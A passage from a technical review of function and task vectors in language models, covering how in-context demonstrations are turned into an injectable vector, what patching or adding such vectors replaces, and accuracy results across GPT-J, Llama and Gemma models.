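The experiments suggest that the model gets from the demonstrations to the answer in the following steps. Steps 1 to 4 form the demonstration-reading pathway, and steps 5 and 6 use its result. The steps are listed in logical order, but in a real model they overlap across layers.

1. *Pairing.* Heads at each demonstration's output read the input of the same demonstration, so the state at *cold* comes to include its relation to *hot*.
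2. *Contextualisation.* Later demonstrations and the query input take in information from earlier demonstrations, mainly about the kinds of inputs and outputs and sometimes about the task.
3. *Weighting.* Heads at the query position, many of them FV heads, match their attention queries against the keys at the demonstrations' outputs, which sets each demonstration's share of the attention. Unambiguous demonstrations tend to receive more. With arbitrary labels, the match also depends on the query input.
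4. *Collection.* The same heads add up the values from those positions according to the weights and write the result into the residual stream at the query position. The sum of the FV heads' outputs is the prompt's function vector. Weighting and collection together make up aggregation.
5. *Reading the query input.* Heads at the query position bring in information about the word to be answered, such as *early*.
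6. *Applying the task.* Later layers combine the task information with the query input and raise the probability of the answer, *late*.

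## What adding a vector at a middle layer replaces

Injecting a vector into the model's hidden state during a zero-shot prompt skips some of the steps that lead from the demonstrations to the answer, but some of the heads that normally perform those steps keep working. What the vector replaces also depends on whether it is added to the existing state or overwrites it.

### Adding a vector and replacing a state

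Both methods can make a model answer *late* on the zero-shot prompt *early →*. Todd and colleagues run GPT-J on the prompt up to layer 9, add the antonym vector to the state at the arrow, and then run the remaining layers.

Hendel and colleagues instead overwrite the arrow's state after some layer $L$ with the state recorded after the same layer on a few-shot prompt with a dummy query input, such as *tall*. The last token of the zero-shot prompt doesn't have to be an arrow, because the patch erases that token's state and earlier positions can't attend to it.

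As a simplification, let $c$ be the part of the arrow's state that is the same in every prompt, $q$ what the arrow has gathered about *early*, $d$ what it has gathered about the dummy *tall*, and $t$ the task information. The function vector contains only the part of $t$ that the chosen heads carry, $t'$. Real states don't divide this cleanly, and the function vector also contains some background from its heads.

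| Intervention | State at the arrow |
|---|---|
| None | $c + q$ |
| Function vector added | $c + q + t'$ |
| State from a dummy prompt patched in | $c + t + d$ |
| Average few-shot state added | $2c + q + t$ |

The patch can transfer more task information, because the copied state includes the outputs of the MLPs and all the heads up to layer $L$. But it erases the information about *early* at the arrow and brings in some information about *tall*.

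The last row is a variant in which Todd and colleagues averaged the whole state over few-shot prompts and added the average to the state in a new prompt. On zero-shot prompts, GPT-J reached 9.5% this way, compared with 57.5% with the function vector. One likely reason is that the addition doubles $c$. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so a larger common part makes $q$ and $t$ relatively smaller. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same addition reached 79.5% on shuffled-label prompts.

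The next table compares the two main methods on *early →*, step by step.

| Step | Function vector added | State patched in |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Does not run; the vector contains its result | Does not run; the patch contains its result |
| Contextualisation | Does not run; the vector contains its effect on the demonstrations but not on *early* | The same |
| Weighting and collection | Heads run without demonstrations; the vector supplies the average output of the chosen heads on other prompts | Heads run without demonstrations, and the patch erases what they wrote up to layer $L$; it supplies what the arrow had collected by then on another prompt |
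| Reading the query input | Runs in all layers | Runs, but only what the arrow reads after layer $L$ survives |
| Applying the task | Runs | Runs |

In a zero-shot run, the heads still produce an output, but not their usual one. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so without demonstrations to attend to, the weight goes to other tokens. In their review of earlier work, Adler and colleagues note that excess attention tends to land on a few uninformative positions, typically the first token.

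Neither method restores the influence of the demonstrations on the state at *early*, because information never flows back to earlier tokens.

### Function-vector heads above the injection layer

At least two of GPT-J's ten FV heads, head 10 in layer 12 and head 6 in layer 24, are above layer 9, where Todd and colleagues inject the vector. A third, head 1 in layer 8, runs before the injection.

The two later heads still run after the injection. On the prompt *early →*, each adds its output to a stream that already contains its average output from few-shot prompts. On a shuffled-label prompt, these heads can also read the scrambled demonstrations, so their output may work against the vector. The method therefore adds an estimate of the FV heads' usual output rather than replacing their computation.

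The vector also delivers some information early. After the injection, layers 10 and 11 can respond to the output of a head in layer 12, which they can't do in an ordinary run. The output of head 6 in layer 24 arrives 15 layers early. In GPT-J, an injected vector loses most of its effect around layer 19, about two thirds of the way through the network, so in a few-shot run this head writes at a point where an injected vector would have little effect. Its high FV score may come from a more direct effect on the answer's score, in which case its output probably plays a different role when it arrives at layer 9.

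Adding each head's output at its own layer worked about as well on most tasks, so adding the vector early is probably not what makes it effective.

In Hendel and colleagues' patch, by contrast, the state copied after layer $L$ can't contain the output of any head above $L$. Those heads have no demonstrations to read in the patched run, so the information they would have collected is missing. If the patched model still answers well, that information is mostly unnecessary for the task.

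### Accuracy on zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts

Todd and colleagues injected the vectors about a third of the way through each network. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country–capital, English–French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Injection layer | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
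|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures include only the queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten intact demonstrations. They measure how much of the model's few-shot success the vector recovers, so the ceiling is 100%. At 57.5%, GPT-J, given the vector and no demonstrations, correctly answered 57.5% of the queries it could answer with ten demonstrations. When Todd and colleagues dropped this filter for GPT-J, accuracy fell slightly, and only on a few tasks.

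Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In a separate zero-shot test with the same kind of vector, GPT-J scored 83.2% on country–capital, 70.5% on capitalisation, 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on English–French and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, the vector gave average zero-shot accuracy of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. It had little effect in GPT-J on four tasks that the model could do when given demonstrations: putting a word's first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and classifying sentiment.

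Top-1 accuracy can also miss part of the effect. For the query input *wolf*, GPT-J with the English–French vector gave a wrong answer, but the vector greatly raised the probability of the first token of the right answer, *loup*. Todd and colleagues found that the words whose probability rose most were usually plausible answers to the particular query. With the country–capital vector and the query input *South Africa*, for example, the probability rose most for the beginnings of *Pretoria* and other South African place names. It rose much less for capitals in general, so the model was still using the query input to choose the answer.

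### What scrambled demonstrations still provide

With the vector added, GPT-J is 42.5 points short of the ceiling on zero-shot prompts but only 9.2 points short on shuffled-label prompts. The shuffled-label demonstrations therefore add about 33 points beyond what the vector provides. This difference is almost the same in GPT-NeoX and about 13 points in Llama 2 70B.

Several things could account for the difference:

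- *Layout.* Ten question-and-answer pairs show that a short answer should follow. After a single question, a model might start an explanation or repeat the input.
- *Answer type.* A shuffled country–capital prompt still lists capitals, so the model can learn what kind of word to give.
- *The query input.* Shuffling the labels leaves the inputs in place, so earlier countries can still affect the state at *Germany*. Bakalova and colleagues found that this raises accuracy on country–capital in Gemma 2.
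- *The task itself.* Some tasks, such as athlete–sport, are easy to guess from wrong labels.

The results of Todd and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations. One way to test the first would be to add the vector to prompts that keep the layout but replace every word with a random one. Accuracy near the zero-shot figure would mean the layout contributes little.

The choice of heads makes such a gap more likely. The causal test starts from shuffled prompts, so the vector may lack information that these prompts already contain, such as the layout. High accuracy on shuffled prompts therefore doesn't show that the vector alone can replace reading the demonstrations. The zero-shot result is the better test of that.

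The smaller gap in Llama 2 70B suggests that a larger model depends less on the context. It could also mean that Llama's 100-head vector carries more of the missing information than GPT-J's ten-head vector.

### Learning and rule application

Hendel and colleagues divide in-context learning into a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, which turns the demonstrations into a vector, and a rule application $f$, which uses the vector to answer the query. In their experiments, $\mathcal{A}$ consists of the first $L$ layers of the run on the dummy prompt, and $f$ is the whole patched run on the zero-shot prompt, including the early layers' processing of the query *early* as well as everything after the patch.

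A model could instead, for example, find the demonstration whose input is most similar to the query input and base its answer on that one. The relevant demonstration would then depend on the query input, so no vector computed without that input could fully replace the demonstrations.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models: GPT-J, three models from the first LLaMA series (7 to 30 billion parameters), and three Pythia models (2.8 to 12 billion). They chose $L$ by measuring accuracy on a separate development set. Across the models, patching preserved about 80% to 90% of few-shot accuracy, while the same models without demonstrations or a patch got 10% to 20% of answers right. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA 13B, in percent.

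| Task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with patch | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Antonyms | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| Last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| First item of a list | 77 | 100 | 100 |

Over all 18 tasks, the averages for this model are 15%, 79% and 87%. The model usually gives the first item of a list without any demonstrations, so that task is an easy case. The patch did much worse on some translation tasks in other models. Pythia 2.8B got 76% of English–Spanish translations right with demonstrations but only 26% with the patch.

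On a few tasks, the patched model did better than the few-shot one. Pythia 12B named the next letter correctly 96% of the time with the patch and 76% with demonstrations. Demonstrations can evidently lower accuracy once the model has the task information, perhaps because later heads copy letters from them.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Todd and colleagues, because Hendel and colleagues use different tasks and prompt layouts and count all query inputs, including those the few-shot model gets wrong.

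The high accuracy shows that a model can work as $f$ and $\mathcal{A}$ describe, but not that it normally does. In a few-shot run, the layers after $L$ can still attend to the demonstrations, and may use them even if they don't need to. Two procedures can also reach similar accuracy while getting different queries right. A stricter test would compare their answers on each query, including the wrong ones.

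Hendel and colleagues also checked whether the vector depends on which examples are used. In LLaMA 7B, they extracted 50 vectors per task, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, as expected if the vector mainly encodes the task. The remaining differences between same-task vectors could still affect accuracy, which this analysis did not measure.

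The dummy query was necessary. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking attention to the query input instead, which would also have kept its content out of the vector, but this performed poorly. The heads at the arrow may need some query input to collect task information properly, or the blocking may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

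### Demonstrations of one task and the vector of another

A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations that could conflict with the vector, so Hendel and colleagues also patched a state for one task into a few-shot prompt for another. Suppose the prompt is *go → went, eat → ate, sing →*. They overwrite the state at the final arrow with one recorded on a prompt such as *go → going, eat → eating, walk →*. The model answers *sang* if it follows the demonstrations and *singing* if it follows the vector.

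The experiments used three pairs of tasks. The third column of the table shows accuracy on the prompt's task without a patch, and the last column shows accuracy on the vector's task when the two tasks conflict.

| Task in the prompt | Task in the vector | Prompt's task, no patch | Vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Letter to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
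| Present to past tense | Present to *-ing* form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model usually performs the injected vector's task, even though the layers after the patch can still attend to every demonstration of the original task. This is good evidence that these layers don't simply read the task again from the prompt. If they did, the model would go back to performing the original task.

The demonstrations may still have some influence. On zero-shot prompts, the same method scored at least 0.96 at returning the first item of a list in six of the seven models, compared with 0.78 in this test. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the conflicting demonstrations may be partly responsible for the lower score. They report accuracy only on the vector's task, so we can't tell whether the remaining answers followed the demonstrations or were wrong in some other way.

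The two tasks in each pair also take the same kind of input. Past-tense demonstrations show that the query input is a verb, which is just as useful for producing *singing*. The prompt therefore conflicts with the vector only over the rule. Pairing tasks with different kinds of input, such as country-to-capital demonstrations with an antonym vector, would create a stronger conflict.

Lastly, the patch overwrites the information about the original task in the arrow's state. If most FV heads are below the patched layer, few are left to collect that information again, so the output would follow the vector even if the model would otherwise have given the demonstrations equal weight. The result shows that the later layers depend on the state at the arrow, but not what a model would do if a vector conflicted with an intact state for another task. Adding the vector instead of patching the state would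 come closer to testing that.

### Other layouts and ordinary sentences

A vector's task information mostly carries over to prompt layouts other than the one it came from, though some of its effect seems to depend on a familiar layout. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from question-and-answer prompts and tested them in GPT-J on 20 other layouts, such as *input: … output: …* or a plain arrow. Accuracy averaged 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and 76.2% on shuffled-label prompts, compared with 6.2% and 32.3% without the vector. They describe these results as similar to those for the original layout, but accuracy is about 15 points lower in both cases and varies widely between layouts.

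They also put the query word into ordinary sentences that don't look like an exercise. They added the vector at the last token of the sentence and at each new token the model produced, and counted an answer as correct if it appeared within five tokens. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with each vector, in percent. Without a vector, accuracy never exceeded 12.5%.

| Sentence | Antonym | Capitalisation | English–French | Past tense | Plural |
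|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2 | 94.3 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 82.9 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7 | 84.5 | 41.7 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1 | 76.1 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 36.0 |
| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 46.0 | 97.8 | 45.6 | 55.8 | 81.1 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7 | 81.5 | 44.2 | 57.2 | 77.0 |

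The last sentence is another conflict test because its correct completion is a synonym. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed it with the antonym about half the time. In the dictionary sentence, more than a dozen words separate the query word from the point where the model answers, so the model must find the word on its own. Reading the query input therefore still works and doesn't depend on the word's position in a familiar layout.

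The sentence results are surprisingly good for past tenses, where the same model got only 19.7% on zero-shot prompts. Part of the difference may come from the more lenient scoring, which allows five tokens, and from adding the vector again at each new token. The repeated addition also has side effects. With the English–French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated correctly and then kept writing in French. The vector apparently has a broader effect than translating one word, such as a general shift towards French.

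### Injection layer, strength and later models

Todd and colleagues add the same vector whichever layer they choose, so differences in its effect between layers show only where the rest of the network can still use it. The vector works best in the early and middle layers, and its effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. The largest models show the strongest effects and the steepest drop. On tasks that select an item from a list in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy varied much less with the layer.

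Hendel and colleagues copy the state from the same layer into which they patch it, so changing $L$ changes both the source layer and the target layer. If $L$ is very early, the state at the arrow doesn't yet contain the task. The rise in their curve therefore reflects when the task information arrives, and the fall reflects when it is too late to use it. All three LLaMA models peaked at a similar intermediate layer, although they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

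Wang and colleagues later repeated the injection on zero-shot prompts in six newer models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, using function vectors extracted from single prompts. They multiplied the vector by a strength $\alpha$, so that the new state is $\mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha v$. They tried many combinations of layer and strength and reported the highest accuracy.

| Model | Heads in the vector | Layers in the model | Layers tried | Strengths tried |
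|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 208 | 26 | 0–9 | 1–25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 672 | 42 | 0–13 | 1–30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 of 1,472 | 46 | 0–15 | 1–30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 of 512 | 16 | 0–5 | 1–4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 of 672 | 28 | 0–19 | 0.5–4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 50 of 1,024 | 32 | 0–22 | 1–24 |

Taking the best of many results raises the score even if no setting is really better than the others. Suppose a vector has a true accuracy of 60% at each of 50 settings, and we test each setting on 100 prompts. Each measurement then has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points from chance alone. If the measurements were independent, the highest would average about 71%, which is 11 points too high. In practice they would share the same prompts and be strongly correlated, so the error would be smaller. The published procedure describes no separate set of prompts for choosing the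 setting, whereas Hendel and colleagues used one to choose $L$.

The strength matters more for interpretation. At $\alpha = 1$, the vector is as large as the FV heads' usual contribution, so a success shows that this contribution is enough for the model to perform the task. If a vector only works at $\alpha = 20$, it still points in a useful direction, but the model never receives that much of it in a few-shot run. A high strength could also make up for missing task information from heads outside the chosen set. Wang and colleagues report the best accuracy over all strengths, so their scores don't show how well the vectors work at $\alpha = 1$.

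This scoring suits Wang and colleagues' question of how a vector's quality changes when they alter the run it comes from, but it is less suitable for measuring how much of few-shot performance a vector recovers. The newer results support the finding that injection induces tasks in more recent models, but their percentages shouldn't be compared with the 57.5% for GPT-J.

All these experiments used open-weight models, the largest of them Llama 2 70B from 2023. Injection requires direct access to the residual stream, which the developers of closed frontier models generally don't give to outside researchers. Mainly those developers, therefore, can test how well the results carry over to their models.

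## What the later layers do with the vector

The antonym vector is the same for every query input. It makes the model answer *late* on *early →* and *cold* on *hot →*, so it can't contain either answer. Todd and colleagues argue that the layers after the injection compute the answer. They reject the alternative that the vector is a fixed displacement that turns the representation of any word into that of its answer. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, allow some arithmetic of this kind, since adding the same difference to the vectors of many countries gives roughly the vectors of their capitals.

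### Why a fixed offset can't produce antonyms

Let $a$ be the embedding of *big* and $b$ the embedding of *small*. Suppose that adding a fixed offset $c$ turns any word into its antonym. Each word is the antonym of the other, so

$$a + c = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad b + c = a$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $a + 2c = a$, so $c = 0$ and $a = b$. The two words would then need identical embeddings, which they don't have. The same argument applies to longer cycles. Seven steps of a fixed "next day" offset lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7c = 0$.

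Todd and colleagues tested such cycles with vectors for the next and the previous item in a series, such as days, months or letters. Given *Sunday* and *z* as queries, GPT-J answered *Monday* and *a* with the next-item vector, and *Saturday* and *y* with the previous-item vector. Without a vector, it repeated the query. These are selected examples, but accuracy on the full tasks also rose well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and all three sizes of Llama 2.

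A fixed offset fails even though the model only has to give the right word the highest score, not land exactly on its embedding. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a constant added to the last layer's state changes a given word's score by the same amount on every prompt. Suppose the model scores *big* 5 and *small* 3 on the prompt *big →*, and the reverse on *small →* (invented numbers). The constant would have to favour *small* over *big* by more than 2 to correct the first answer, and *big* over *small* by more than 2 to correct the second. It can't do both. The vector's effect on the scores must therefore depend on the query input, and only the layers after the injection can create that dependence.

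### The loss of effect in late layers

A function vector has almost no effect when injected in the last third of the network. If it were simply a word offset, it should work at any depth, because the residual stream carries any addition through to the last layer. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the middle layers that perform the task. They contrast this with the word offsets that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in transformers, which work best in late layers and hardly at all in early ones.

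The inference is too strong, because the drop shows only that the vector needs some processing, which could be linear. If the remaining layers just multiplied the vector by a fixed matrix that turned it towards the right output words, a late injection would miss that step too.

The vector's scale may also contribute to the drop. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), which tested function vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models, suggests that the vectors may need scaling up in later layers because the residual stream grows and the models normalise it. A vector of constant length would then have less influence in later layers, regardless of what those layers compute. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to deeper layers already holding states specific to producing the task's answer.

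*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the layers where injecting a vector works with those where the answer becomes readable. Its vectors are mean differences between activations, not sums of head outputs. Nadaf read intermediate states with the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a state as if the network ended there. Injection worked best in layers 2 to 8, but the answer was readable only in layers 28 to 32. Steering with the vectors was at least as accurate as the logit lens on every task in every model. A more flexible lens, fitted separately to each layer, succeeded in only one of the 14 cases where the vector worked but the logit lens failed.

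Injecting the vectors greatly changed the lens readings from the intermediate layers in Mistral models but barely changed them in Llama and Gemma models, although steering worked equally well. The vectors may therefore not produce the answer in the same way in all models.

### What the vectors decode to

The unembedding matrix also turns a function vector itself into a ranking of words. Todd and colleagues did this for GPT-J.

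| Task | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Country–capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English–French | word fragments and stray symbols |

For most tasks, the function vector decodes to words of the right kind for an answer, but the antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, which are rarely the answer. Injecting it with the query input *static* raised the log-probability of *evolving* by 4.0 and of *dynamic* by 3.7, which multiplies their probabilities by about 55 and 40. The log-probability of *lesser*, the vector's own top word, fell by 0.3. The words that gain most from the injection are therefore not the ones the vector decodes to.

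Hendel and colleagues decoded whole states instead of sums of head outputs. In LLaMA 13B, the top twenty tokens for the French–English state included *English* and *translate*, and those for the previous-letter state included *alphabet* and *preceding*. None of these words appeared in the prompts, but most of the other tokens had no clear connection to the task. In Pythia 12B, the country–capital state decoded to common words such as *the* and *in* and to single capital letters. Patching it still raised accuracy from 19% to 58%, so a vector can evidently work without decoding to anything meaningful.

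To test whether the decoded words are enough, Todd and colleagues built new vectors from them. Let $D(v)$ be the distribution over words that a vector $v$ decodes to, and let $Q_{tk}$ be the distribution for task $t$ restricted to its top $k$ words. They searched by optimisation for the vector

$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk}, D(v)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between distributions. The rebuilt vectors matched their targets almost perfectly. The table gives GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with each vector, in percent.

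| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country–capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English–French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The top 100 words account for almost none of the effect on four of the six tasks. They account for much more of it on country–capital, where promoting a list of capitals may be a large part of the task, although results there varied widely between runs.

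The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words but a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect match over the whole vocabulary would nearly determine the vector's direction. A vector rebuilt this way should work well even if the model never uses it as a list of words. The failure of the top 100 words is better evidence that a function vector contains more than a preference for certain outputs.

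### Sums of function vectors

If vectors stand for operations, adding them might combine the operations. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as *Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France*. They extracted one vector for copying the first item, one for copying the last, and one for naming the capital of the first. Then they computed a vector for a task that none of the three performs:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

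For the list above, the right answer is *Paris*. The table compares accuracy with ten demonstrations, with a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task, and with the computed vector. These percentages include the queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J: few-shot | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: computed | Llama 2 70B: few-shot | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: computed |
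|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Capitalisation | 91 | 64 | 76 | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| English–French | 45 | 16 | 6 | 84 | 13 | 17 |

In Llama 2 70B, the computed vector did at least as well as the extracted one on all eight tasks tested. Translation failed with either vector, so the addition was not the problem there. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because in Llama 2 13B the computed vector reached only 37% on capital cities, against 73% for the extracted one.

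Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it are separate components, and that a vector can trigger each one. The successful sums support this, since the later layers apparently respond to "last item" and "capital" independently. But the sums don't show that these layers are linear, because an MLP could process each part nonlinearly and still treat them separately if they affect different neurons.

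### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Extraction limits an experiment to the vectors that a model produces from demonstrations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, removed that limit by training a vector $\theta$ directly. They added $\theta$ to the state at the last token and, with the model's weights fixed, trained it to maximise the probability of the right answer on zero-shot prompts. For antonyms, they trained on 240 word pairs and used another 160 to decide when to stop.

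The tests covered three word tasks (capitals, capitalisation and antonyms) and four classification tasks, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for function vectors and 37.8% for vectors taken from whole states. Eight demonstrations gave slightly less than 80%. Trained vectors were more accurate than both kinds of extracted vector at every layer.

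This comparison somewhat disadvantages the extracted vectors, because it injects at layer 16 of 32, while Todd and colleagues usually inject about a third of the way through the network. Training also uses hundreds of labelled answers, so a trained vector may do something that the model never does when it reads demonstrations. The result shows that a single vector can be enough for these tasks, but it doesn't show that a few-shot prompt produces that vector.

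Trained vectors also seem tied to particular output words. The vector for SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, reached 46.2% on RTE, a similar task with the same labels, but at most 1.3% on the other tasks. Yet trained vectors can also be added to combine tasks. The sum of an English–French vector and a masculine–feminine vector performed well above both the zero-shot and few-shot levels at turning words like *actor* into *actrice*.

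Unlike extracted vectors, trained ones had some effect when injected late, which is evidence against a depth beyond which the model can't use any vector. However, the published average includes four tasks with a small fixed set of labels, and these may account for much of the late success. The argument about *big* and *small* implies that no vector added after the last layer could make a model give antonyms in both directions.

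### The heads that pass the vector on

An attention head at the final arrow can attend to the arrow itself, so a vector added there also becomes part of what the head reads. If the head gives the arrow a weight of $A_{ii}$, its output changes by roughly

$$A_{ii}\, W_O W_V\, \theta$$

leaving aside normalisation and any change in the attention weights. The pair of matrices $W_O W_V$ is called the head's OV circuit.

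Yang, Cho and colleagues tested this route by adding up $W_O W_V \theta$ for all heads after the injection, rescaling the sum to the length of $\theta$, and injecting it in place of $\theta$. In Llama 3.1 8B this restored much of the accuracy gain. It also worked in four of the seven other models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. The sum only roughly approximates what the heads do, because it gives every head the same weight, including heads that barely attend to the arrow.

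A version with MLPs in place of heads recovered much less, and combining the two added nothing. Yang, Cho and colleagues conclude that the heads are the main route. But they fed $\theta$ to each MLP alone, without the rest of the state at the arrow, so if the MLPs matter because they combine "opposite" with *early*, the test removed an input they need. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), which studies how models use function vectors, finds a larger role for MLPs. In its account, they use the task representation to control what information later attention layers exchange, and they apply the inferred function to the new query.

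The ablation results are more consistent across models. Yang, Cho and colleagues estimated how much the answer depends on each head by multiplying the size of the head's output by the size of the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that output. They then set the outputs of the top 10% of heads after the injection to zero and, separately as a control, those of a random 10%. Removing the top heads reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones in all eight models.

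Many of these key heads are in the layers just after the injection, and five of the models have a second cluster near the end of the network. They attend more to the last few tokens, where the vector is, than random heads do, since random heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt.

Selecting heads by their effect on the answer doesn't separate those that pass the vector on from those that bring the word *early* to the arrow, since the answer depends on both. FV heads are also defined using runs with demonstrations and key heads using runs without them, so a head above the injection layer could be both an FV head and a key head.

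### How linear the passage is

Yang, Cho and colleagues also tested whether a single matrix can describe what the remaining layers do to the vector. On the film-review task SST-2, they fitted a matrix $W$ so that $W\theta$ approximates how injecting $\theta$ changes the final state. They added random noise to $\theta$ during the fit, because repeating the same vector over many prompts would determine $W$ in only one direction.

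They used $W$ to calculate a vector that should raise the scores of both labels, *positive* and *negative*, when injected at the same layer. This vector worked about as well as the trained one at most layers. They also split $W$ into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors injected early decoded to unrelated words before the rotation and task-related words after it. The rotation barely changed vectors injected late. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change from early to late behavior came at layers 18 to 20 of 32.

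On this account, the later layers mostly rotate the vector towards the output words. The account needs no nonlinear step, and it also explains why extracted vectors fail when injected late, since too few layers remain to rotate them.

A constant shift of the final state is enough for the task of classifying film reviews. In this invented example, the vector adds 3 to each label's score on every prompt.

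| Prompt | Score of *The* | Score of *positive* | Score of *negative* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good review, no vector | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Good review, with vector | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Bad review, no vector | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Bad review, with vector | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Without the vector, the model starts a sentence with *The*. With it, the model gives the right label for both reviews, because the sentiment was already present in the scores. The vector only has to make the model answer with a label, and the calculated vector fits this role because it combines the directions for the two labels. The experiment shows that the instruction to use certain labels passes through the layers almost linearly. The experiment doesn't test tasks whose answer words change with every query.

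The two accounts also use "linear" differently. For a fixed query $x$, the change in the final state could be close to $J(x)\,v$, where $v$ is the injected vector and $J(x)$ is a matrix that depends on $x$. The effect would then be linear in $v$, but nonlinear in $v$ and $x$ together. For film reviews, $J(x)$ may be about the same for every review. For antonyms, $J(\textit{early})\,v$ has to favour *late* and $J(\textit{hot})\,v$ has to favour *cold*. Todd and colleagues are therefore right that later layers compute something specific to the query on antonyms and cyclic tasks, but the loss of effect in late layers is weak evidence for it. The account by Yang, Cho and colleagues fits tasks with a fixed set of labels better. Fitting one matrix to antonym prompts and testing it on new words would show where the linear description fails.

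### What the injected run shares with a few-shot run

For the antonym vector to work on *early →*, the model has to do several things that it also does after the demonstrations in a few-shot run. The experiments provide stronger evidence for some of these steps than for others.

| Step after the injection | Evidence in runs with an injected or patched vector | Tested by ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads bring the query input to the arrow | Answers change with the query input; Hendel and colleagues' patch erases what the arrow had read earlier, and the model still answers well | Only the earlier reading, through the patch |
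| Heads pass on the vector's information | The OV sum restores much of the gain in five of eight models | Yes, by removing key heads in eight models |
| MLPs combine the task with the query input | The antonym argument requires some step of this kind | No; the MLP experiment replaced the vector but removed no MLP |
| Later layers turn the result towards output words | Early vectors need several layers before their effect is readable | No; the evidence comes from varying the injection layer and fitting a matrix |

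Even ablating the key heads in injected runs doesn't show whether the model uses the same heads in few-shot runs. Ablating them on ordinary few-shot prompts would help settle this. If accuracy fell about as much, injection probably relies on the mechanisms the model uses after reading demonstrations. If it fell much less, the model may have other ways to reach the answer when demonstrations are present, or the trained vector may depend on heads that few-shot prompts hardly use.

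## Recognising a task and learning one from the examples

GPT-J can already produce antonyms after training, so the demonstrations *hot → cold, big → small* only have to indicate which of the relations in its weights applies. If a prompt instead labels fruits *Foo* and furniture *Bar*, the demonstrations have to supply the mapping itself, because nothing in the weights connects a chair with *Bar*. An injected vector can therefore just identify the relation in the antonym task, but it has to encode the mapping in the *Foo*/*Bar* task.

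Researchers use "recognising" and "learning" a task in more than one sense. In the broad sense, a model recognises a task it met in training and learns a new one from the examples. Experiments on classification often use a narrower sense that goes back to Pan and colleagues (2023), in which recognition means finding the set of possible labels, such as *positive* and *negative*, and learning means finding which label goes with which text. Learning in this sense can still draw on knowledge from training, since a language model can judge the tone of a film review without demonstrations.

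### Separate heads for labels and for the right label

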